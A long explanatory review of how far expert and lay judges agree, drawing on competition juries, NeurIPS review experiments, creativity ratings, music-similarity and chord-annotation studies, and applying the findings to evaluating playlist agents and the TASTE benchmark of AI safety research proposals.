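Some errors affect a whole jury in the same way, and repeating the judgment may not reveal them. At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium, pianists play in an order that the organisers draw at random. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours found that this order was correlated with the results across eleven consecutive competitions, though it was unrelated to ability. A jury that heard the same pianists again in the same order might repeat the bias and seem reliable. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) also reports strong evidence of bias in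 the rankings of the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999.

Ginsburgh and van Ours asked whether pianists who score well have more success afterwards because the score helps their careers or because they are better pianists. Slots are drawn at random, so pianists who get a favourable one are no more talented on average than the rest. If they go on to do better, their higher scores must have helped them. Economists call a random influence of this kind an instrumental variable, and Ginsburgh and van Ours used it to show that high scores did contribute to later success. The method assumes that the slot affects a career only through the score, which would be false if, say, concert promoters also paid more attention to pianists in the favourable slots.

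Later success is a poor test of a jury's judgment, because the jury helped to cause that success. The same problem would arise if someone judged a playlist agent by whether its songs became popular after it had recommended them to millions of listeners.

Other studies disagree about whether experts judge music better than the public. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law collected data on almost every major classical competition of the last 40 years and studied those in which both a jury and the audience award prizes. Winning the audience prize predicted winning future competitions, but coming first with the jury did not. Juries were also less likely to choose women and musicians from the host country as winners, while audiences did not put either group at a disadvantage. However, Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2003), in *Expert judgment versus public opinion*, concluded that factors unrelated to quality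 affected expert juries in national finals for the Eurovision Song Contest less than they affected the voting public.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers.

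The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 percent, so kappa was only about 0.35. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for random committees. The true disagreement may be a little higher, because the 23 percent figure counts 118 papers as agreements that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, before either committee made a decision. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27 percent.

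The committees agreed least about the very best papers. One chose 29 for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. When the bar is very high, many good papers lie just below it and few lie above, so small errors can change most of the selection. The committees also considered how broadly a paper would appeal, which may be more subjective than its quality. For similar reasons, two good curators who each pick 15 songs from a large catalogue could easily choose almost entirely different ones.

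Some of the disagreement came from error, where one committee noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In other cases, expert reviewers disagreed about how much a contribution was worth. The chairs asked the senior reviewers in charge of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and received feedback on 99. The senior reviewers considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48 percent of these cases, stood by their own committee in 45 percent, and thought the other committee was right in 7 percent. A survey of that year's authors suggests that careful reading would not remove all the disagreement. People who had written several papers together, and presumably knew them well, disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

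Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a review score is opinion. They divided each of about 6,000 scores from 2014 into a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to the individual reviewer. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leaving leniency aside, the remainder made up about half of the variation, and they call this half subjective. But no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the remainder mixes lasting opinion and error in unknown proportions.

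The part that reviewers share may also be smaller than half. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence regard as consistent with their estimate. But each average came from at least three reviewers. If single reviewers correlated at 0.50, averages of three would correlate at about 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Working backwards from 0.55 gives only about 0.29 for single reviewers. The estimates may differ because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, which could make their scores more alike than those of reviewers who had no contact.

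Reviewers may be better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Among 414 accepted papers from 2014, scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. This resembles Hodgson's finding about disliked wines, but the evidence is weak. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations measure influence rather than quality.

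### Experts without a rubric

Psychologists who study creativity report much better agreement among experts. Many of them use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. A researcher asks people to make something, such as a collage or a poem, and recruits experts in that field to rate the results for creativity. Each expert works alone and rates the items relative to one another. The experts receive no definition of creativity or list of criteria, and they don't have to explain their ratings. The researcher then averages the ratings. The technique assumes that the experts in a field are the final authority on what is creative in it.

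Kaufman, Baer and colleagues write in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008) that the reliability of these ratings typically exceeds 0.70 and often reaches the 0.90s. These figures describe the average rating of a whole panel, which often has ten or more experts. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.70 for ten judges implies a correlation of only about 0.19 between two of them, and even 0.90 implies only about 0.47. The technique can therefore produce a stable average, which is enough for some research, even when the experts agree rather little with one another.

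Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether the judges have to be experts. They asked 205 college students to write a very short science-fiction poem in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6.

The students' average was more reliable than the poets' (0.94 against 0.83), but only because there were so many students. With ten students, its reliability would have been 0.58. The same formula gives a correlation of about 0.3 between two poets and about 0.12 between two students.

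The poets' and students' averages correlated with each other at only 0.22. Error in the ratings does not explain this, since two averages this reliable could have correlated at up to 0.88. The large student panel measured the students' collective opinion of the poems well, but that opinion was mostly different from the poets'. An evaluator who replaces ten experts with a hundred crowdworkers may therefore get a more reliable score that reflects the crowdworkers' taste rather than the experts'.

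The experiment does not show that the poets were right, and students are the people to ask about which poems students will enjoy. The gap between novices and experts can also be smaller for other kinds of work. On short stories by students, novices' average ratings correlated with experts' at 0.71, although the novices agreed with one another less than the experts did. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews such comparisons and suggests that people with some experience in a field may be a reasonable compromise when experts are too expensive.

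Different kinds of experts can also disagree. When Amabile first tested the technique, she had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate collages by 22 girls. The psychologists understood children but had no training in art. The artists' ratings correlated with the art teachers' at 0.65 and with the psychologists' at 0.44.

### Measuring shared and private taste

None of these studies separates private taste from error, but the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp did so for faces in 2006 by having people rate the attractiveness of the same photographs twice. His beholder index is the private variance divided by the sum of the private and shared variance. An index of 0 means that all stable preferences are shared, and 1 means that none are. He found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgments of faces.

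*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applies his method to art as well. The researchers recruited 95 women in Vienna, mostly psychology students with little knowledge of art, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. The women returned a week later and rated them all again. About half of them rated according to their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

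| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater severity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The beholder index was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces. Counting rater severity as private taste too would raise the figures to 0.79 and 0.44. There is no good way to put a margin of error on the index, so the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

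Two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.20, but the reliability of the group's average rating was 0.92. Reporting only the group figure would have hidden how much the women differed.

Later studies of faces support the rough balance Hönekopp found between private and shared taste. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* finds that the two contribute similarly to judgments of facial attractiveness. A 2015 twin study, which drew on an online test with more than 35,000 participants, estimated that people agree about half the time. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, even identical twins disagreed, and most of the differences came from experiences unique to each person. If so, people's private taste in faces reflects their own experiences and isn't just a failure to see what others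 see.

### Why people agree less about human-made things

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, measured agreement on five kinds of image by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, give the results as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for the insides and outsides of buildings, and 0.31 for artworks. The correlation between any two people's ratings would be lower, at roughly the square of each figure, or about 0.7 for faces and 0.1 for art.

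Vessel and colleagues found that people repeated their own ratings about equally well for every kind of image, so the lower agreement about art and buildings was not simply due to carelessness. In a second experiment, each person rated both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. People again agreed more about landscapes, with no difference in consistency. The pattern also held when the researchers measured preferences by behaviour. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes this task, in which people could keep an image on the screen for longer by pressing keys rapidly.

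Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone in similar ways. Judging a face or a place can affect everyday decisions, so different people learn to value the same features. A painting has no such common use, so viewers rely more on their own memories and associations. Abstract paintings may be an extreme case because they don't show a common subject.

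Newer studies only partly support this explanation. Isik and Vessel had 50 people watch short videos of landscapes and dance. Agreement about the landscape videos was between 0.39 and 0.54, lower than for the photographs and not reliably higher than for dance. But the researchers had deliberately chosen landscape and dance videos that divided viewers to a similar degree in a pilot study, which would have hidden part of any natural difference between the two.

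Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, ran a stricter test by publishing their predictions in advance. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and speaking the words to an adult or a baby. They expected people to agree most about lullabies, because these exist across cultures, and least about opera, because it takes specialised skill. The 62 listeners agreed about equally on lullabies (0.51) and opera (0.49), and less on pop (0.40). The researchers expected no difference between the two kinds of speech, but listeners agreed more about speech to babies (0.54) than about speech to adults (0.36).

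Private taste made up 59 to 75 percent of listeners' stable preferences, depending on the kind of voice. The ratings also contained a lot of error. Each listener rated all 330 recordings twice, usually about a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average.

All of these percentages depend on which faces, paintings or voices the researchers chose. If people rate only similar items, they have little to agree about, and private taste looks large. If the Vienna researchers had chosen paintings whose average appeal varied twice as widely, the shared variance would have been four times as large, and the beholder index would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.42 without any change in anyone's private taste. When an evaluator compares several strong playlist agents and all the lists are good, much of the remaining preference for one or another will probably be private.

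### Who should judge an agent, and how often

The Vienna figures for abstract paintings can give a rough idea of how many judges an evaluator needs and whether to ask them again. Suppose playlists divide people as much as those paintings did, and the score should represent how much the host likes a playlist. One rating from her would then have a reliability of about 0.73, and the average of two would have a reliability of about 0.85. Other people's opinions are a poor substitute, because even the exact average opinion of the whole population would correlate with her stable preferences at only about 0.5. For faces, that correlation would be about 0.8.

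If the score should represent the average opinion of an audience, adding people helps more than collecting more ratings from each person. When ten people each rate a playlist once, their average has a reliability of about 0.70. Asking the same ten again raises it only to 0.73, while adding ten new people raises it to 0.82. Repeating a fraction of the playlists, mixed in among the others without warning, may be enough to estimate the error.

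To save money, an evaluator could ask a few curators to predict what the guests would like instead of judging by their own taste, but should test this method before relying on it. In Vienna, the other half of the women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. This worked fairly well for faces, where shared taste rose from 45 to 51 percent of the variance. For paintings, shared taste rose only from 16 to 18 percent, and error rose from 23 to 31 percent. These women knew little about art, and professional curators might do better.

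If the score should represent the opinion of curators, the poetry experiment suggests that a large crowd can't replace them. Each judge should hear the playlists in a different random order, so that a bias like the one at the piano competition doesn't always favour the same agent.

Even when a panel is unanimous, a second panel may disagree. At NeurIPS in 2021, both committees were unanimous on 24 papers but came to opposite decisions. An evaluator can estimate how often this would happen with playlists by sending a tenth of them to a second panel that has no contact with the first.

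## Listening tests and annotation studies in music research

Researchers in music information retrieval (MIR) develop software to search, sort and recommend music. They have compared programs with human listeners for about twenty years, so they faced the problem of disagreeing judges long before anyone built a playlist agent. In 2005 a laboratory at the University of Illinois started the Music Information Retrieval Evaluation eXchange (MIREX), a yearly campaign in which research teams submit programs and the organisers test them all on the same music. For most tasks, the organisers compare a program's output with labels that people made beforehand, such as a song's genre or the moments where a new part begins. For a few tasks, people listen to the program's results and grade them.

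### Grading how alike two songs sound

In MIREX's Audio Music Similarity task, the organisers chose random songs as queries, and each program searched a large collection for the songs that sounded most like each query. The organisers removed songs by the query's own artist and kept each program's top candidates, usually five. A grader listened to the query and a candidate and rated their similarity on two scales. The BROAD scale had three levels (not similar, somewhat similar and very similar), and the FINE scale ran from 0 to 10, or from 0 to 100 in later years. Researchers mainly compared programs by their average FINE scores.

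In 2006, six programs searched 5,000 songs for matches to 60 queries, and three graders judged each of the 1,629 resulting query-song pairs. Jones, Downie and Ehmann (2007), in *Human Similarity Judgments*, found that all three graders chose the same level on the BROAD similarity scale for 30 percent of the pairs and three different levels for 7 percent. Their counts imply that any two graders agreed 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 38 percent expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.21.

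Some of the disagreement may have come from scoring habits. One of the 24 graders never called a pair very similar, while another put more than 78 percent of pairs in the middle level. The vague question probably contributed too. In a companion task on melodies, the organisers told graders to ignore differences in instruments, and kappa was 0.37. For audio similarity, they said only that the songs should sound similar, so two listeners could follow the instruction and still reach opposite verdicts if one attended to the voice and the other to the beat.

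Jones and colleagues warned that using a single grader could skew the results. They thought two per pair might be enough, which would free graders to judge more queries. From 2007, MIREX used 100 queries but only one grader per pair. That may be a reasonable way to rank programs, since extra items often help more than extra raters, but it means we can measure how well the graders agreed only for 2006.

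In *On Inter-Rater Agreement in Audio Music Similarity*, Flexer (2014) reanalyzed the 2006 FINE scores and found correlations between graders of 0.37, 0.40 and 0.43. When one grader had scored a pair between 9 and 10, the other two gave it 6.54 on average, which Flexer called an upper bound on the score any program could achieve. The best program of 2006 averaged 4.30. In 2009, however, a program called PS2, which compared songs by timbre and rhythm, averaged 6.46, statistically indistinguishable from 6.54. No winner from 2010 to 2013 did as well. Flexer concluded that no program could beat PS2, because disagreement among graders would hide any further improvement.

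### Why 6.54 is not a ceiling

A program that chose songs to suit one grader perfectly would get about 6.54 from another grader. It could do better by choosing songs that everyone finds similar to the query, as in this invented example with four candidates:

| Candidate | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Song B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Song C | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
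| Song D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Flexer's method finds every score of 9 or 10 and averages the scores the other two graders gave the same songs. Here the average is 6.5, but a program that returned song D would score 9.

Pairs like song D do exist. In 2006, all three graders called 61 pairs very similar. Luck must have played some part in that, so new graders would probably rate those pairs lower. The size of the drop follows from the correlation between graders, about 0.40, and the average of all the FINE scores. *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity* (Flexer and Grill, 2016) gives that average as 3.93. If three graders' scores for a pair average 9, a fourth grader should give it about 7.3, still well above 6.54.

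A program would need five such songs for each query to average 7.3, and the 61 pairs work out to only about one for each of the 60 queries. But for each query, the graders heard only about 27 of the 5,000 songs, the ones that six early programs had picked. Nobody knows how many better matches were in the rest of the collection, or how high an average a program could have reached.

The figure of 6.54 also depends on the programs that supplied the pairs. When two graders' scores correlate at 0.40, the second grader's score tends to be only 40 percent as far from the average as the first's. The first grader's scores in the top band averaged about 9.6, which is 5.67 above the overall average of 3.93. Adding 40 percent of that difference to 3.93 gives 6.2, close to what Flexer found. If better programs had raised the overall average to 6 and the graders had agreed no more than before, the same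 calculation would give 7.4, so the supposed limit on the programs would have risen because the programs improved.

It is also unclear whether any program reached the bound of 6.54. PS2 entered every year from 2009 to 2014, always searching the same collection. Flexer and Grill pooled its scores from all six years, and the average was about 55.5 out of 100, 9 points below its 2009 result and significantly below the bound. They accept that 2009 may have been an outlier. Sturm and Flexer (2023) still report in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* that programs reached the bound in 2009.

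The pooled figure implies that PS2 averaged about 54 in the other five years, 11 points lower than in 2009, although neither the program nor the collection had changed. The difference must have come from the graders and the queries. Anyone who compares agents' scores from different rounds of a test faces the same problem and can reduce it by entering an old agent in each new round.

Something other than disagreement among graders may have stopped progress after 2009. Some MIR researchers blame the programs' measurements of recordings, which they argue leave out psychological and cultural information that listeners use. *Agreement among human and automated estimates of similarity in a global music sample* offers some support. In that study, 62 Japanese participants rated the similarity of 30 traditional songs from around the world. They agreed with one another moderately, about as much as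 participants in earlier studies. The algorithms' estimates matched their ratings poorly whichever way the researchers calculated similarity, so the programs had plenty of room to improve, at least on that music.

Programs can also reach the level of human agreement simply because the humans disagree more. Flexer and Grill studied a MIREX task in which programs mark where one part of a song ends and the next begins. Through 2015, even the best program matched the annotators significantly less well than the annotators matched one another. With the stricter of two error tolerances, though, the gap was no longer significant for classical and world music, where the annotators agreed least.

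### Asking again after two weeks

Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021), in *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation*, tested whether listeners' disagreement about song similarity was stable. They ran two listening tests and repeated each after two weeks. One used songs from five distinct genres, and the other used songs from a single genre, almost all of them new to the participants. In both tests, people agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with other people's. They agreed less when all the songs came from one genre, and their mood at the time affected how closely they repeated their earlier ratings.

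Sturm and Flexer describe intra-rater agreement as only slightly higher than inter-rater agreement. This difference measures private taste, so its small size suggests that listeners have few lasting personal ideas of what makes songs similar. Most of their disagreement would then be error, including the effects of mood, and a program would improve little by learning each listener's idea of similarity.

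The study may have understated personal differences, because the researchers deliberately chose participants of similar age and musical background to reduce variation within the group. A jazz drummer and a teenager who listens mostly to pop might have more distinct and lasting ideas of similarity. Agreement was lower within one genre because participants could no longer use differences in genre to judge similarity. In interviews for *Can We Increase Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Modeling General Music Similarity?* (2019), a pilot for the same research, participants' answers suggested that genre was a major factor in their judgments.

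This result is about how alike two songs sound, and a listener can be unsure about that while knowing very well which of the two she would rather hear. When the women in Vienna rated how much they liked abstract paintings, nearly half of the variance in their ratings came from private taste. The similarity studies therefore don't give developers of playlist agents a reason to think personalisation is pointless.

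Researchers can take similarity from existing sources instead of running listening tests, but then they have to choose a source. *Recovering Expert Critic-Sourced Network Adjacency between Musical Artists from Acoustic Distributions* (2026) uses critics' mentions of artists together as evidence of similarity. It cites an earlier comparison of experts' lists, critics' mentions and listeners' behaviour, which found only limited agreement. The paper therefore treats the link between critics' mentions and similarity as an assumption to test.

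### Experts who hear different chords

Listeners still argue about the opening chord of the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night", even though writing down a song's chords seems more like a factual task than judging similarity, since the musicians played particular notes. In *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019) recount a conversation in which the guitarist Gary Moore said which chord he thought it was. George Harrison, who had played on the record, showed him a different fingering, and Moore objected that it didn't sound like that. Harrison knew what he had played, but a listener hears several instruments at once, along with whatever the studio added.

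Koops and colleagues hired four professional musicians to label the chords of 50 popular songs, beat by beat. Each was to write down what they would need to play the song on their own instrument in a band. On average, two annotators gave the same root note for 76 percent of a song's length. Agreement fell to 73 percent when the labels also had to distinguish major from minor chords, and to 54 percent when they included sevenths and the lowest note.

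Some of these differences clearly reflect a point of view. In Rick James's "Super Freak", the guitarists more often wrote the chords of the guitar part and the pianists those of the piano part. If the guitar holds one chord while the bass moves, an annotator can write a single chord or a new version of it for every bass note, and neither is wrong. Other differences may be slips, but the annotators labelled each song only once, so the data can't distinguish slips from differences in point of view. Some differences must be consistent, though, because Sturm and Flexer report that researchers have had some success training a system to predict individual annotators' labels.

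Koops and colleagues treat the agreement between annotators as a "subjectivity ceiling". They report that the best chord-recognition programs in MIREX 2017 exceeded it by about 10 percent, and suggest that the programs had become tuned to the habits of particular annotators. The table gives some of the supporting figures, in percent. Researchers often train and test such programs on Billboard, a set of chord labels for American chart songs.

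| Comparison | Root | Major or minor | Sevenths | Sevenths and lowest note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four annotators with one another | 76 | 73 | 60 | 54 |
| The four annotators with the Billboard labels | 77 | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Best program, Billboard 2012 test | 86 | 86 | 63 | 61 |
| Best program, Billboard 2013 test | 81 | 78 | 58 | 56 |

The programs' lead is large for simple chords on the 2012 test, but it shrinks or disappears for complex ones. The comparison is also loose, because the programs and the annotators worked on different sets of songs.

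A program can match people better than they match one another just by predicting the most common answer, so even a clear lead would not show that it had learned one person's habits. If annotators always divided between two chords in the same proportion, 73 percent agreement would imply a split of 84 to 16. A program that always chose the more popular chord would match 84 percent of the labels, 11 points more than one annotator matches another. The lead would be smaller if the disagreement were concentrated in a few passages where opinion is evenly split. Still, a program that had learned only what most musicians hear could lead by about as much as Koops and colleagues found.

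Their explanation may still be right. Two experts agreed on each set of Billboard labels, and a program trained on many such labels could learn their conventions. To test this, researchers could run the programs on the 50 songs and compare the output with the labels from each of the four annotators, none of whom had worked on Billboard. A program that had learned the common opinion should match all four fairly well, while one that had learned the Billboard experts' habits should lose its lead. An agent that matches a benchmark's experts better than they match one another needs the same test with new experts.

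### Differences that users don't notice

Averages over hundreds of judgments can separate programs precisely even when the graders disagree a lot. Flexer mentions as a worry that two graders of the same pair in 2006 differed by more than 20 points out of 100 over half the time, while the best and worst programs of 2012 were only 17 points apart. But differences between graders largely cancel out in an average. The 2012 winner's scores had a standard deviation of 28 points, so if its 500 scores were independent, their average had a standard error of about 1.3 points, far less than the 17-point gap.

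Urbano, Martín and colleagues (2011), in *Audio Music Similarity and Retrieval*, tested how reliable such gaps are. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 programs of 2009, 54 percent showed a statistically significant difference in FINE scores. The researchers then repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of queries and checked whether both gave the same result. With 40 or more queries in each set, about 3 percent of comparisons were significant in one set but not in the other. The two sets never showed significant differences in opposite directions. Low agreement between graders therefore did not prevent MIREX from finding real differences between programs, as Flexer's argument about PS2 would suggest.

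Urbano, Downie and colleagues (2012), in *How Significant is Statistically Significant*, asked people recruited online to compare the results of systems from the 2011 MIREX task. Some statistically significant differences were too small to make a practical difference to these users. The share of users who called two systems equally good never exceeded about 80 percent. Flexer reads this as an upper bound on user satisfaction, because some people will always disagree about the quality of a recommendation.

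A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two programs' average scores differ by 5 points and single scores have a standard deviation of 28. With 500 scores for each program, the difference is significant in a simple test. But if a listener hears one song from each program, the song from the better program will score higher only about 55 percent of the time. A 17-point gap raises that to only 67 percent. An evaluator who reports that one playlist agent is significantly better than another should also report how often listeners prefer its playlist, since that is the difference a user would notice.

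### A horse that seemed to do arithmetic

A difference can be real and noticeable even when the test measures the wrong thing. In the early 20th century, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for tapping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst kept the questions the same but changed how people asked them, and found that the horse was responding to the questioner's unintended movements. Asking more sums in the usual way would not have revealed this. Bob Sturm, a music information retrieval researcher, calls a program a "horse" if it scores well by using cues irrelevant to its task.

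In one test, Sturm took programs that seemed to recognise musical genres and filtered the recordings in ways that listeners could not hear. Some filters reduced the programs' accuracy to the level of guessing, and others raised it to 100 percent. Sturm had selected the filters to have these effects, so the test does not show which cues the programs used on ordinary recordings. But a program that identified genre from what people hear should not have changed its answers. In another case, Sturm and Flexer report, researchers found that a genre-recognition program was relying on frequencies too low for people to hear.

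Sturm and Flexer demonstrate the problem with a collection of ballroom dance music in eight styles. Their best simple models named the right style for 72 percent of the test recordings, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. Dance competitions have strict rules about tempo, so a model can often identify the dance from its speed alone, without recognising its rhythm. When they stretched or compressed the recordings by up to 15 percent without changing the pitch, the models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing. A waltz played a little faster is still a waltz, so the models had been relying on tempo.

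Testing on new recordings did not expose the mistake. The same models were right 62 to 68 percent of the time on a larger collection that other researchers had downloaded from the same website more than a decade later. Dance and tempo were still linked in that collection, so the models could keep relying on tempo. A benchmark that adds new items from its usual source may likewise let models keep using a shortcut.

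Sturm's argument also bears on proposals to replace human graders with something cheaper. One researcher found that scores based on whether two songs shared a genre label correlated highly with the 2006 graders' ratings, and argued that they could replace the graders in large tests. Flexer notes that this remains controversial. The correlation comes from a year in which the graders' scores decided the ranking. Once teams know that genre decides the score, a program that recognises genre from inaudible cues could win without finding songs that sound alike. An LLM judge that agreed well with curators on last year's agents could fail in the same way once developers train agents to score well with it.

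### Applying this to playlist agents

The methods in these studies apply to playlist agents better than the numbers do. Similarity and chord labels describe what people hear, whereas a playlist should suit their preferences. Fifteen songs that closely resemble the one the host named would score very well in the MIREX similarity task but could make a monotonous playlist for a dinner. Neither the correlation of 0.40 between graders nor the 73 percent agreement on chords can therefore serve as an estimate of how much curators agree about playlists.

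Sturm's kind of test is easy to adapt. An evaluator could keep the same songs but remove the agent's written explanations or hide the names of famous artists. If the scores change, the judges were responding to something other than the music. The evaluator could also make a change that ought to matter, such as moving the loudest song to the quietest part of the evening. An LLM judge that reads only titles and artists might not notice, and its score would then be a poor measure of how the playlist sounds.

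Evaluators can also ask how well a system serves a specific purpose, which is a better question than whether two songs sound similar. Flexer suggests testing complete systems on a task such as building a playlist. For 2014, the MIREX organisers planned a challenge in which people would use each team's system to look for background music for a short video and then rate the experience. A stated purpose, such as "for a late dinner", gives judges something definite to assess. It can also reveal differences in taste that a vaguer question would hide, such as whether a late dinner should be quiet.

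## Benchmarks that score AI models against expert judgment

Anthropic called its Opus 4.7 model more "tasteful" when it released the model in April 2026. In Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), a spokesperson explained that the model's outputs came closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". An evaluator can test such a claim by checking how often a model's choices match those of practitioners, but practitioners disagree with one another.

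*TASTE*, The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI. It is separate from TasteBench, the design benchmark. For each pair of proposals, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Models that could tell good proposals from bad ones might take over part of the work of deciding what to study.

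### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. It started from 93 proposals by human researchers and inferred questions that could have prompted them. For each question it drafted 80 new proposals, and AI graders narrowed these to three, favouring drafts that resembled the human ones. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions. The selection probably raised their quality, but it may also have made them harder to tell apart. Of all the scores they received, 72 percent were 2s or 3s on a five-point scale.

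Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and privately gave each one an overall score, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores and confidence. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

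The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not influenced them. If discussion only made partners defer to each other, agreement between the pairs would not rise.

### Discussion helped only the confident

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Random guessing would match 50 percent of the time.

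| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53 percent for all judgments before discussion to 68 percent for confident judgments after it. Without the confidence filter, agreement fell from 53 to 49 percent after discussion. Filtering for confidence without discussion raised agreement only to 59 percent.

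Perhaps discussion teaches people when to be confident. A researcher who hears a good objection may keep her score but stop being sure of it. Averaging a confident researcher's first scores with her partner's gave 57 percent, so discussion may add something that averaging doesn't.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The 68 percent comes from 58 comparisons, which gives it a standard error of at least 6 points, so the rise from 59 percent could easily be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with the other pair rose only slightly, from 59 percent for all first judgments to 62 percent for confident judgments after discussion. Agreement also rose for the other six researchers who were still strongly confident after discussion, but each contributed only two to eight comparisons.

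Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further, from 68 to 83 percent, but left only 18 comparisons. Before discussion, the same requirement lowered agreement among confident judgments from 59 to 46 percent. The requirement is supported by more data for proposals written for different questions, where it raised agreement after discussion from 64 to 79 percent.

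### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5, another Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About 26 percent came from one researcher's error, either misreading the proposal (17 percent) or not knowing about relevant earlier work (9 percent). Another 11 percent arose because both researchers found the text confusing or were unsure how well the proposal had to answer its question.

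Real differences of opinion explained 44 percent of the cases. In 23 percent of all cases, the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment might show which of them was right, but until then neither had made a mistake. In another 21 percent, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is closer to taste in the strict sense. One researcher, for instance, preferred a simple project as a necessary first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree. The remaining cases fitted none of these categories.

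The breakdown makes it more surprising that discussion alone failed. If discussion had corrected every error and each correction had produced agreement, overall agreement would have risen from 53 to about 65 percent. It didn't, perhaps because four minutes per proposal was too short, or because discussion led the two pairs to different views. The sorting may also be unreliable, because Fable 5 both devised and applied the categories, and because people can't mention causes they haven't noticed.

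### How well humans and models do

Each gold label in TASTE is one researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the other filters. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another 27, so a score on TASTE mostly measures agreement with two people.

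In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and often only the researcher who set the gold label had read both. To estimate how well humans would do, Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the label. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score matched the gold label 77 percent of the time. The two scores may come from people with different standards, which adds noise and probably makes the estimate too low. Agreement was 83 percent on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but those pairs cover only 50 of the 92 labels.

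Four proposals appear ten times each among the 92 pairs, and excluding them lowers the estimate of human agreement to about 70 percent on the remaining 52. The original estimate may be too high because the same ratings were used to justify the filters and to calculate agreement. Having a new group of researchers rate the same pairs would give a better estimate.

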